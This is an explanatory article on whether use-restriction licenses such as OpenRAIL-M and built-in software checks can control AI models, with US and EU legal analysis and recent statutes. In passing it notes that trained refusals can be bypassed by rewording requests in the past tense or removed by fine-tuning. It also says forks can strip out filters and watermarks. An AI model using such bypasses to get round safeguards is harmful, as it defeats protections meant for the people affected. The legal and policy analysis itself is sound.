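# How well software toolchains and use licenses can control AI

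## How licenses and built-in checks are meant to control AI

Developers who publish an AI model or a software tool often want to allow some uses and prevent others. A university group, for example, may want people to use its image generator in classrooms and design studios, but not to make fake photographs of real people. The group can try to control use in two ways. It can add a use restriction to the license, the legal text that gives others permission to copy and change the work. A use restriction, which much of the literature calls a behavioral-use clause, forbids certain uses, such as surveillance or harassment. The group can also write a built-in check, which is code in the tool that blocks, marks or logs certain uses. However, anyone who receives the work can copy it, change it and publish the result, and may leave out the restriction or the check.

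Few research teams can pay for a custom legal agreement (McDuff, Korjakow et al., *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, 2024), so teams often either release their code with no restrictions or don't release it. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), who works on licensing at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, opens a defense of use restrictions with a developer in this position.

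### Models, toolchains and forks

How much control a developer keeps over an AI model depends on what it releases. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma, is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT, stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. The provider can inspect requests and close accounts, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do for copies that others have downloaded. Releasing the weights alone does not make a model open source. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) reserves that term for AI whose makers also release the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it.

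The same model can be available both through a company's servers and as downloadable weights, with different rules for each. On Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked in *GEMMA API. Important question* which terms covered some hobby projects built on Gemma 4. The reply was that Google's service terms and prohibited-use policy applied because the projects reached the model through Google's servers. Anyone who downloads the Gemma 4 weights gets them under Apache 2.0, a permissive license that requires little beyond keeping notices.

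People who download a model's weights usually modify them by training the model further on their own data, compressing it to fit a smaller machine, or merging it with another model. Each result is a derivative model. Google reported more than 100,000 variants of Gemma in its release announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026).

To produce such a variant, developers need a toolchain, meaning the frameworks, libraries, drivers and hosting sites they use to build and run AI. A developer might download Gemma from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a site that stores and distributes models), load it with the PyTorch framework and run it on a graphics chip through Nvidia's driver. Many of these tools can be forked, which means that others can copy the project, then change and maintain their copy independently. For example, a user could fork an image program that watermarks every picture by copying its source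 code, deleting the watermarking step and publishing the result under a new name.

### Inside a RAIL license

Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL licenses, are the best-developed attempt to attach use restrictions to AI. *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, published by the volunteer group RAIL Initiative, defines them as licenses that forbid certain applications and require anyone who passes the material on to impose at least the same prohibitions. The prefix "Open" means that recipients may also use the material free of charge and relicense it as they choose, so long as the prohibitions stay. A letter at the end of the name shows what the prohibitions cover: D for data, A for applications, M for models, S for source code.

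BigScience (2022), the research collaboration that built the language model BLOOM, adapted BLOOM's license into OpenRAIL-M, a license for any model. Paragraph 2 grants every recipient a copyright license to reproduce the model, build on it, sublicense it and distribute it, and describes that license as perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable. A patent license follows on similar terms. BigScience took these grants from the permissive licensing tradition, and on their own they differ little from Apache 2.0.

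The difference lies in Attachment A, a list of thirteen forbidden uses. Some depend on what the user is trying to do: spreading verifiably false information to harm others, harassing people, impersonating them without consent, or exploiting minors. Others are forbidden however carefully someone does them, such as giving medical advice, making fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights, or predicting whether someone will commit a crime. The list also bars breaking any applicable law and publishing machine-generated content without a clear statement that a machine produced it. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a page of questions and answers, recommends that users whose purpose is on the list but harmless write to the licensor for individual permission.

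Paragraphs 4 and 5 contain the flow-down clause, which requires anyone who passes on the material, or a modified version, to impose the same restrictions on the next recipient. Suppose a company trains BLOOM further on insurance documents and sells the result. It may charge money and write its own contract, but it must include the restrictions in that contract "as an enforceable provision", notify its customers of them and require the customers to comply. BigScience defined "derivative" broadly to include a new model trained to imitate the old one, even if it learned only from the old model's outputs. "Distribution" includes offering the model as an online service. The restrictions do not cover the accompanying source code. Some companies have turned the clause into instructions for developers. For example, SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide* states that a custom model made from BLOOM must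 carry the same or equivalent restrictions.

OpenRAIL-M adapts an idea from copyleft licenses such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms and provide the source code. OpenRAIL-M requires distributors to pass on only its prohibitions, and they can keep the source code private.

The license has few terms on breach. A recipient who files a patent lawsuit loses the patent license, but no other event, including use of the model for a forbidden purpose, ends any of the rights. Paragraph 7 reserves the licensor's right to restrict forbidden use "remotely or otherwise", and the RAIL Initiative's answers leave enforcement to the licensor's discretion. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, found it uncertain who could enforce the terms once a model had been passed on. If BigScience publishes a model,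 a second company improves it and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone, the license does not settle whether the victim, BigScience or only the second company may sue.

BigCode, the initiative behind the StarCoder programming models, revised the OpenRAIL-M wording. Google wrote its own contract, the *Gemma Terms of Use*, for the earlier Gemma models. The harshest remedies are in a sample license printed in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022). That paper, which first circulated in 2020, made the founding argument for this approach.

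| License text | What a forbidden use leads to |
|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M (BigScience) | No termination clause; the licensor may restrict the use, remotely or otherwise |
| OpenRAIL-M v1 (BigCode) | Compliance with the list is a condition of the permissions |
| Gemma terms (Google) | Google may end the agreement; the user must then delete all copies and derivative models |
| Sample license (Contractor and colleagues) | The licensor may end the license, disable the software through instructions built into it, demand the return or destruction of copies and post a public notice for a year |

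The lists of prohibited uses can also change. OpenRAIL-M attaches its thirteen restrictions to the license, whereas the Gemma terms refer to a separate document, Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which Google reserves the right to update.

### The case for use restrictions

Contractor and colleagues started from what large laboratories were already doing. OpenAI at first released only a small version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of deceptive and abusive text, and then offered GPT-3 to researchers only through its own servers. But some developers cannot run servers or do not want to withhold their work. There were many ethical guidelines, but nobody could enforce them, and legislation comes late. Licenses already existed, and developers could use them immediately. If a licensee broke the terms, the owner could sue for breach of contract, infringement of intellectual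 property, or both.

Sample clauses drawn from existing documents were meant to show that use licenses were workable. The Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical guidelines for AI, includes a principle against using AI to spread lies. In the clause based on it, the licensee promises not to do so and to put countermeasures in place on discovering it. Other clauses came from factsheets, in which developers record how they tested a model and where it fails. One weather model was trained only on data from the northeastern United States, so the sample clause forbids using it to forecast weather anywhere else. Restrictions of this sort are based on what the developer knows about the product's limits, not on concerns about malice.

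The paper predicts that licenses will have much of their effect without lawsuits, because company lawyers read the terms before engineers may use a tool and prefer to avoid litigation. This is plausible for a bank or a hospital, but not for an anonymous harasser with a home computer, who has no legal department and little to lose. The paper acknowledges several weaknesses: a licensor may never learn of a violation, an independent developer can hardly enforce a license against a large corporation, and a license nobody enforces may become another empty ethical gesture. It also stresses the importance of specific wording. The license of JSON, a common data format, requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", and most users can persuade themselves that they comply.

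*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) lists BLOOM, the image generator Stable Diffusion, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and several DeepSeek models among the major models released with use restrictions, along with a sizable minority of the smaller projects on Hugging Face. Stable Diffusion's license is based directly on BLOOM's, while Meta and Google wrote their own. Other prominent model families, including Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen, were released under ordinary open-source licenses, and Google switched to one for Gemma 4 in April 2026.

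### The open-source objection

Programmers had argued about use restrictions long before AI, and the open-source movement had ruled them out. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) forbids licenses that discriminate against persons or groups (clause 5) or fields of endeavor (clause 6). Under clause 6, for example, a license may not ban use in business or genetic research. The clause's stated aim is to keep commercial users in the community.

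Bans on particular uses or users make programmers uneasy even when they support the cause, because a ban can outlast its purpose. The University of California, Berkeley, once licensed an electronic design program on terms that barred the South African police from using it. After apartheid ended, the license still covered existing copies, and every version derived from them had to carry the ban.

The free software movement, an older and more explicitly moral relative of open source, lists the freedom to run a program for any purpose first among its essential freedoms. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, the movement's founder, Richard Stallman, argues that use restrictions would fail and would be wrong even if they worked. States enforce licenses, so a ban on torture would not bind a state that tortures. People also disagree about ethics. If every author added their own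 prohibition, an operating system assembled from hundreds of components would carry hundreds of sets of restrictions, and users would switch to proprietary products. Stallman also objects on principle, comparing a program to a pen and arguing that nobody should accept a pen sold with conditions on what its owner may write.

In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, applied this to RAIL licenses by name and declared them nonfree and unethical. In the same statement, quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the foundation also objected that RAIL licenses do not require anyone to release the training data, training settings or source code. A company can therefore withhold everything users need to control their own computing and still advertise its license as responsible.

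There is no real dispute that use restrictions contradict the four freedoms that define free software, and McDuff and colleagues accept this. Contractor and colleagues add that version 3 of the GPL forbids attaching such restrictions to code it covers, although Apache 2.0 lets people put new terms on derived works.

Stallman predicted many incompatible lists of restrictions, and the evidence so far partly supports him. McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licenses into only 22 kinds, and almost every license covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. But the wording differs between licenses. For example, BigScience, Meta and Google each define their ban on harassment differently, so a product built on all three models must comply with three sets of terms.

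The pen comparison is weaker for AI than for text editors, because an AI weather model has known failure conditions and a pen does not. But a developer can publish those conditions without forbidding any use. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) treats licenses as one tool among several, alongside ethical charters and model cards, the standard documents that describe a model's behavior and limits. Someone who opposes use restrictions can still support model cards.

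### Four kinds of toolchain control

According to Stallman, developers can legitimately influence how their software is used only by choosing which functions to write. Controls in the toolchain extend that power. They fall into four types, based on what someone who forks the software must do to escape them.

The mildest built-in check is a default, a setting the tool starts with. For example, a chat program might load an instruction to decline medical questions before the user types anything. Users can override the default by editing a settings file, without forking the program. A fork can also change the default for everyone who installs it.

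Built-in checks take more work to remove. If an image program runs every picture through a nudity filter, people who fork it have to find the filter in the source code, delete it, make sure the rest still runs, and delete it again whenever they take in an update from the original project. This is routine for a competent programmer, and one person's edit serves all later users of the fork. A developer can instead build the obstacle into the weights by training the model to perform badly in a forbidden domain. McDuff and colleagues think the lack of ways to trace misuse may lead developers to do this. Removing the obstacle then requires retraining the model, which takes data and computing time.

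A lock makes the tool depend on something the user does not have, such as a secret key or a response from the developer's server. Digital rights management (DRM), which limits how people can use a copy of a film or game, is a familiar example. Anyone who forks the tool has to obtain the missing item or remove the component that requires it. If they can edit that component's source code, the lock is no stronger than a built-in check. But a lock in a closed driver or in the chip remains even if they fork every open part of the toolchain.

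The remote powers in the licenses above depend on locks of this kind. Paragraph 7 of OpenRAIL-M reserves a right to restrict use remotely, but that clause alone does not connect the licensor to a file of weights on a private disk. A working switch raises a separate objection. Hall (2026), in *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches*, reports that the Free Software Foundation is also concerned about who controls such switches and whether users will have any say.

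Hosting sites add rules that are separate from the software. A model hub can require users to log in and accept terms before a download, and it can take a model down. Developers of a fork can avoid these rules by moving their files to another site, without changing the code. However, they lose the hub's search traffic and its links to other tools, which may bring a small project most of its audience. Users of a hosted model cannot avoid the provider's rules this way, because the provider never gives them the weights. Contractor and colleagues therefore consider it easier to enforce terms by cutting off service than by going to court.

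### Survival and effect

We can ask of every control described so far whether the restriction remains in copies and whether it changes what people do. Evidence about one is often mistaken for evidence about the other. A thousand derivative models may include Attachment A word for word even though nobody who runs them opens the file. It is also possible for a fork to drop a filter within a day of release while most people keep using the original with the filter on.

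Advocates tend to conflate passing on a license's restrictions with deterring misuse. *BigScience OpenRAIL-M License*, the license's entry in the OECD's public catalogue of AI tools, concedes that restrictions alone may not prevent misuse. It offers the flow-down clause as the remedy because the clause extends the deterrent to users of derivative models. That works only if the terms deter the people who receive them, and counting license files cannot show whether they do.

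Licenses bind people, while built-in checks act on the software itself. A license applies to users whatever software they run, including a fork with every check removed, but it has no force until somebody discovers a breach and decides to act. Breaches are hard to discover. Scanning tools can detect restricted code in a product, as McDuff and colleagues note, but are much less able to detect how people use it. A built-in check stops careless and malicious users alike without legal action, but only in copies of the software that still contain it. It is also limited to what code can observe. A filter can recognize a naked body in a picture, for example, but cannot tell whether someone is spreading a false story to harm others, which Attachment A forbids.

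## Whether the law makes a use restriction binding

Suppose developer A publishes a model's weights under a license that bans harassment. B downloads the weights and republishes them under the permissive MIT license, without the ban. C finds B's copy, never sees A's terms and uses the model to harass someone. To sue B or C, A needs a legal right that the person sued has violated. The right could come from copyright in the weights or from a contract, and both are less certain for AI models than for ordinary software.

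In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) concluded that AI companies would struggle to enforce most of their terms under US law. Peter Henderson teaches computer science and public policy at Princeton, and Mark Lemley teaches law at Stanford. Users regularly break AI terms, and companies sometimes close accounts, but as of late 2024 they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a ban on harmful use. Cost doesn't explain this well, because some of these developers are among the world's largest companies and some lawyers would take the worst cases for free. Henderson and Lemley suspect that developers hold back because their legal case is weak.

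### Copyright in the weights

A copyright license permits something the law would otherwise forbid, such as copying a program. The owner can attach terms because the user needs the permission. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, C can copy them without permission from A or anyone else.

US copyright protects only the work of human authors. In 2023 the Copyright Office applied this rule to AI output, saying that a person must have exercised "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its expression. Typing a prompt is usually not enough, and the Office compared it to instructing a commissioned artist. A federal appeals court confirmed the human-authorship rule in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author.

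Henderson and Lemley extend this reasoning from outputs to weights. Engineers choose the training data and method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights, and no person chooses any particular number. In their view, an engineer's control over the weights is at least as indirect as a prompter's control over a picture.

Weights are also functional. Copyright does not cover a procedure, process or method of operation, and weights amount to a formula for turning inputs into outputs. A developer could answer that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though it is also functional and few people can read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote by hand, whereas weights have no handwritten original. That distinction is persuasive for a model trained on a crawl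 of the web. It is weaker for a small model that someone tuned on a few hundred examples of their own writing, because a court could find more human choice in the result.

A could look for copyright elsewhere in the release, either in the training data or in the program that runs the model. US law can protect a collection of facts or texts if somebody selected them creatively, but most developers use software to filter an automated web crawl, and the trained model rarely resembles the collection closely enough to count as a copy. The program probably qualifies for copyright, but many other programs can load the same weights, so C could use a different one. OpenRAIL-M's restrictions also don't cover the accompanying source code.

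A developer could also write some text, train the model to memorize it and claim that the weights contain a copy of its own work. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company would try this. Writers and artists who sue AI companies often argue that models store copies of their works, and a developer that made the same argument would strengthen the case against itself.

European courts have started to rule on whether model weights store copies. In November 2025, a Munich court found for GEMA, the German music rights society, holding that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics because prompts could retrieve them. Within days, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the two decisions as contradictory, but the evidence also differed.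 ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) notes that the London court had no evidence of a memorized copy, and lists the case as on appeal. The Munich court issued another preliminary ruling in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies* (2026) treats that ruling as a reason for developers to check the model file itself for copyright risk.

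None of this settles whether a developer owns its weights. The songwriters own the lyrics a model has memorized, so a ruling like Munich's exposes the developer to a new liability without giving it any new right to license.

### Conditions and promises

Even if A owns a copyright in the weights, A may not be able to sue for copyright infringement when a user breaks the ban on harassment. US courts distinguish two kinds of license term. A condition limits the permission itself, so anyone who breaks it is copying without permission and infringes the copyright. A covenant is a promise the user makes in return for the permission, and breaking it is only a breach of contract. The difference matters to A because copyright, unlike a contract, binds people who never agreed to anything.

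Henderson and Lemley cite two appeals court decisions on this distinction. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), Robert Jacobsen gave away software for controlling model trains under a license that required anyone distributing a modified version to credit the authors and describe the changes. A company used some of the files in a commercial product without doing so. The Federal Circuit held that these terms were conditions, so a programmer who charged nothing for software could still sue for infringement.

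The other case, *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), concerned a program that played the online game World of Warcraft while the player was away. Blizzard, the game's publisher, banned such programs in its terms. The Ninth Circuit held that a player who used one broke a covenant. The breach could count as infringement only if it involved a right that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or distribution, and cheating at a game does not. Playing the game does copy it into the computer's memory, but the court did not treat that as enough, because software owners could then turn any behavior they disliked into infringement.

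These rulings affect the two main parts of a RAIL license differently. The flow-down clause governs distribution, so B's breach looks much like the one in *Jacobsen*. The ban on harassment looks more like Blizzard's ban on automatic play, because C makes the same copy of the weights whether the message is abusive or polite. BigCode's version of the license describes compliance with the forbidden-use list as a condition of the permissions. That wording makes the intention clear, but it doesn't create the connection to copying that the Ninth Circuit requires. Copyright is therefore more useful for enforcing the duty to pass on a ban than for enforcing the ban itself.

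### Contracts and people who never agreed

A contract could cover uses that copyright does not, but only if the user agrees to it. Most US courts treat website visitors as having agreed if the site merely showed them a conspicuous link to its terms. Meta and Stability AI go further by making users click to accept the license on their official download pages before they can get the weights. If A does the same, A has a contract with B.

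Copies often reach people without that step. Henderson and Lemley found that Stability AI itself ran a page on Hugging Face where anyone could use a Stable Diffusion model without seeing a link to any terms. People also re-upload models with the license changed or missing, as B did. C has then made no agreement with A, so A has no contract to enforce against C.

Courts have sometimes let a restriction on a particular object or piece of software bind later owners. But they generally dislike restrictions on things that whoever wrote the terms does not own, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that weights are property to which a restriction could attach. An open license makes the problem worse because it encourages recipients to share the model with strangers.

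The flow-down clause is supposed to solve this, but Mitchell criticizes its wording in OpenRAIL-M. Under paragraph 5, distributors must "require" their users to comply, but they don't have to make users "agree". Lawyers read "agree" as a sign of a contract, but not "require" or "comply". If B had kept the list of forbidden uses in a text file next to the weights without asking anyone to accept it, B could argue that this met the requirement, and C could argue that there was still no contract. The wording also doesn't specify whether a distributor must warn violators, threaten to sue them or sue them.

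Mitchell describes a stronger license that would clearly require distributors to bind their users, enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations to the developers upstream. It would also let people harmed by a forbidden use enforce the terms themselves. These changes would make the threat of a lawsuit more credible, but they would still depend on B including the terms. Kate Downing, another lawyer, questioned in 2023 whether a license could be both open and responsible. Henderson and Lemley cite her essay among earlier doubts about enforceability.

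### When copyright law overrides a contract

Even if B clicked "accept" and formed a valid contract with A, a court might refuse to enforce it. Contracts fall under state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect, because otherwise a company could use a contract to forbid copying facts and ideas that Congress left free for everyone to use. Developer A could therefore lose its copyright claim because the weights are unprotected, and also lose its contract claim because the Copyright Act preempts it.

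Federal appeals courts disagree about how far this goes. The precedent more favorable to A is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on disc, with a license that banned commercial use of the consumer version. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings online for money. The Seventh Circuit enforced the license even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract, unlike a copyright, affects only the people who agreed to it. If weights, like the listings, are not protected by copyright, a court following *ProCD* would probably still let A sue B.

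The Second Circuit took a stricter view in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius did not own the lyrics. The court rejected the contract claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction, which copyright law governs. Henderson and Lemley say the Sixth Circuit, and perhaps the Ninth, has also rejected the *ProCD* approach.

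In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup of the federal district court in Northern California used a broader form of preemption. He asked whether the contract would obstruct the purposes of the Copyright Act. Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from X, formerly Twitter, against X's terms. Users owned their posts and had given X only a non-exclusive license. Alsup found that X's claims would conflict with copyright law in three ways: X would gain a power to exclude others that it lacked as a licensee, the public would lose the defense of fair use, and material that Congress had left free would come under private control.

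Alsup was concerned with standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, and he distinguished them from a contract that two sophisticated companies had negotiated. He also accepted that state privacy laws could survive preemption, since they protect something other than copying. His district court decision does not bind other judges, but courts that follow *ProCD* could still adopt his reasoning because, as Henderson and Lemley point out, *ProCD* never addressed this form of preemption.

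A term's chance of being enforced depends on what it restricts. Many AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs of the companies' models. Henderson and Lemley expect these bans to be the least likely to hold up in court, because they restrict copying and because courts dislike contracts that suppress competition. They also see some hypocrisy in the bans, since the same companies defend their own training on other people's work as fair use. A ban on commercial use is more likely to be enforced, particularly in courts that follow *ProCD*, because it resembles a demand for payment.

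Responsible-use terms have the best chance of being enforced. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that copies ChatGPT's answers into social media posts for a disinformation campaign. If OpenAI sued for breach of contract, it could argue that it objected to the deception and the damage to its reputation, and that the copying was incidental. Henderson and Lemley think a court might accept that argument, though Alsup's approach could still defeat the claim.

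For A, preemption reverses the pattern found in copyright law. The ban on harassment is now more likely than the flow-down clause to survive preemption, because harassment has little to do with copying, while the flow-down clause controls how B may redistribute material that, on this assumption, A does not own.

Henderson and Lemley also think developers have a tactical reason to avoid a test case. Companies that scrape other people's websites for training data benefit when courts strike down terms against scraping. If one of them sued to enforce its own terms and won, website owners could cite the ruling against it, whereas a loss might do it little harm.

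### Anti-circumvention and computer-misuse law

Two federal statutes on technical barriers add little protection for A. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) restricts breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, and it restricts tools made for that purpose. It does not help A much, because A published the weights for anyone to download and B had no lock to break. If the weights are not copyrightable, the DMCA helps A even less.

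Henderson and Lemley are unconvinced that a model's trained refusals are a kind of lock, because users can get past them by rewording a request in the past tense, and ordinary fine-tuning can remove them by accident. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that bypassing a model's guardrails was not circumvention under the DMCA. According to Sookman, a New York judge ruled in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025 that ignoring robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website wants automated crawlers to avoid, did not violate the anti-circumvention provisions. A model's license file is likewise an instruction that a user can ignore without breaking any lock.

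The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, once looked like a more promising way to enforce use restrictions, because some courts had let website owners use it against visitors who broke their terms of service. The Supreme Court ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people exceed their authorized access only if they enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, not if they misuse what they may lawfully see. Henderson and Lemley apply this to a user who removes a nudity filter from an image model and makes intimate pictures of a real person. The user may have broken other laws but has not hacked anything, because the developer handed over the whole model.

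Other legal theories fail for similar reasons. In California, a company suing for interference with its computers must show damage to the machines, and C never touches A's servers. Trade secret law does not protect published weights because they are not secret. The provider of a hosted model, however, has a well-tested claim against a user who is banned and then breaks through the login system.

### What A can claim against B and C

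| Defendant | If the weights are copyrightable | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| B, who republished the weights under MIT | Copyright infringement, because B distributed them outside the license; also breach of contract if B accepted A's terms | Breach of contract only, if B accepted A's terms and copyright law does not override the claim |
| C, who broke the ban without seeing A's terms | Probably copyright infringement, for copying without valid permission | No copyright or contract claim |

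If the weights are copyrightable, A has a good case against B. The license allowed B to distribute the model only with the restrictions attached, and B left them out. A could ask the hosting site to remove B's copy and ask a court to stop further distribution.

A could also sue C, since B could not give C a broader permission than A had given B. C's ignorance would not excuse the infringement, although a court could reduce the damages. But A would be suing C for copying the weights, not for harassing anyone, so someone who used B's copy to write birthday cards would face the same claim. C could argue in defense that A had permitted the copying, because OpenRAIL-M grants a license to every recipient. If that defense succeeded, A would have to enforce the harassment ban either as a condition unrelated to copying or as a promise C never made.

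If the weights are not copyrightable, A can sue only B, and only if B accepted the terms. B's breach would be leaving out the flow-down clause, and courts are most likely to find that kind of term preempted. Even if A won, it might gain little. A gave the model away, so a financial loss would be hard to prove, and an order against B would not recall copies that other people had already downloaded. Mitchell warns that a licensor may end up with little more than a court-ordered promise to stop. C's victim could still sue under ordinary laws against harassment or defamation, which do not depend on A's license.

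### Replies to Henderson and Lemley

The argument is weakest where the developer knows the user and has a signed contract. Suppose a hospital negotiates access to a model and promises not to use it for diagnosis. The hospital clearly agreed to the restriction, and Alsup distinguished such negotiated contracts from the mass terms he rejected. Henderson and Lemley themselves accept that courts may enforce specific responsible-use terms against people who agreed to them, particularly in the Seventh Circuit. Their conclusion applies most strongly to open-weight models that pass between strangers.

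Developers might also do better outside the United States, where the Copyright Act's preemption rule does not apply. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU database law does not stop the owner of an unprotected database from limiting its use by contract. EU law, unlike US law, also has a separate right that protects investment in a database even if its arrangement is not creative. The UK's 1988 copyright act treated whoever made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, a rule that might suit a company that trained a model. But courts might not apply these rules to weights. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who doubt that weights qualify for copyright in Canada or the EU, and a contract under European law would still not bind C.

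Other defenders of use restrictions rely less on lawsuits. Muñoz Ferrandis argues that licenses express values and become community norms. On this view, programmers who choose the GPL signal that they belong to a sharing community, and most companies respect that signal whatever the precise legal terms. OpenRAIL licenses are supposed to work the same way. Henderson and Lemley grant part of this, citing research by legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel bound by contracts even where the law would not enforce them. Henderson and Lemley, like Mitchell, also agree with Contractor and colleagues that the threat of a lawsuit deters some users.

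But a signal can also deter the wrong people, changing behavior without reducing harm. Meta's license for Llama 3.2 forbids users to circumvent its safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research. A university scientist may drop a study of how easily the safeguards break, while a harasser ignores the license. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, once warned users in its terms that it would "come find You" to recover money if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property. Researchers testing whether such models reproduce protected images complained of a chilling effect, and Midjourney later removed the passage.

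### Leaving the line to statutes

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures, not companies, should decide which uses of AI to forbid. A statute against making fake intimate images applies to people whether or not they have read a license, and regardless of who owns the weights. Legislators also have to defend their choices in public, while a company can write its terms alone and enforce them when it suits its business. Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce bans on competition long before bans on disinformation.

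Henderson and Lemley acknowledge a drawback to this approach. The First Amendment prevents US governments from banning much hate speech and false speech, but a private contract can forbid both. If courts refused to enforce any responsible-use terms, neither legislation nor contracts could restrict some harmful uses. Henderson and Lemley would therefore like courts to enforce some narrow terms, but they warn policymakers not to rely on those terms.

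Governments have used statutes, for example, to act against AI-generated intimate images. In 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to create such images, under public law rather than the models' licenses. Congress then passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

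### California's AI Transparency Act

California combined the two approaches by using a statute to dictate what a license must contain. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires makers of image, video and audio generators to build hidden marks into the output so that others can identify it. Under the original text, a maker that licensed its generator to another company had to require that company by contract to keep the marking function working. If the maker learned that a licensee had disabled the function, it had to revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

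Henderson and Lemley are skeptical because the required contract may be unenforceable, which they write would leave makers and licensees with little incentive to comply. But the act does not depend on private lawsuits alone. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, describes a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. The state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, and they can also seek court orders against some licensees. These statutory powers do not require a copyright in the weights, but they might not cover someone like C, who may not count as anybody's licensee.

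AB 853, an amendment enacted in October 2025, covers any site that lets Californians download the source code or weights of a generative AI system, according to the National Law Review. That definition fits Hugging Face. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* summarizes the new rule as a ban on distributing systems that do not comply. Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* reports that the ban applies from January 1, 2027, and only to hosts that act knowingly.

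If A's model were an image generator and B had deleted its marking function before republishing it, a hub that knew about the deletion could not legally keep offering B's version to Californians. No one would have to prove that B had agreed to anything. But B could still move the files to a site beyond California's reach, and a hub that did not know about the change would not be liable. The rule also protects only the marking function, so it would not address a missing ban on harassment.

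AB 853 also postponed the start of the act from January 1 to August 2, 2026 (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*). On September 30, 2026, the state enacted another amendment, SB 1000, which took effect immediately. The original act applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 removed this threshold, so the act now applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. A small research group can therefore have the same duties as a large company. SB 1000 also rewrote the obligations concerning licensees, so the 96-hour deadline in the 2024 text may no longer apply.

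### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act gives developers a reason to avoid some license restrictions. Companies that publish general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on those models. The act waives these duties for models under a free and open-source license that allows access, use, modification and distribution, if the developer also publishes the weights and certain information about the model. The waiver does not cover the most powerful models, which the act classifies as posing systemic risk.

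The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret this exemption narrowly. A license does not qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licenses, for example, require services with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. These terms limit who may profit from a model, whereas RAIL licenses restrict harmful uses. A developer who wants the exemption has to consider whether a particular ban still leaves the model free to use in the sense of the act, or choose a license such as Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions.

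## Court records on restrictive open-source licenses

Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI developer that had sued over a ban on harmful use, but owners of ordinary open-source software have sued over license terms since at least 2004. Most of these cases concern the GPL and related copyleft licenses. The flow-down clause in RAIL licenses comes from copyleft, so the cases give some idea of how judges might treat that clause. But most of the owners wanted source code or payment, and very few tried to limit how people used the software.

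### Programmers who wanted source code

Harald Welte, a German programmer, wrote part of netfilter, the firewall code in the Linux operating system. In 2004 he found that Sitecom was selling wireless routers containing this code without including the text of the GPL or supplying or offering the source code. In April a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction that barred Sitecom from distributing netfilter unless it followed the GPL, and the court upheld the injunction on May 19. The court treated the GPL as valid standard terms under German law and reasoned that a company that breaks them loses its permission to copy.

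Welte won a similar order against Fortinet, a firewall maker, in 2005. D-Link argued that the GPL was not legally binding, and in 2006 a Frankfurt court ordered it to reimburse Welte for the cost of buying and examining a device and sending a warning. These sums were small compared with the threat of having to stop selling the product, which depended on the license ending when someone broke it. OpenRAIL-M has no such termination clause, so its licensors would need another way to threaten sales.

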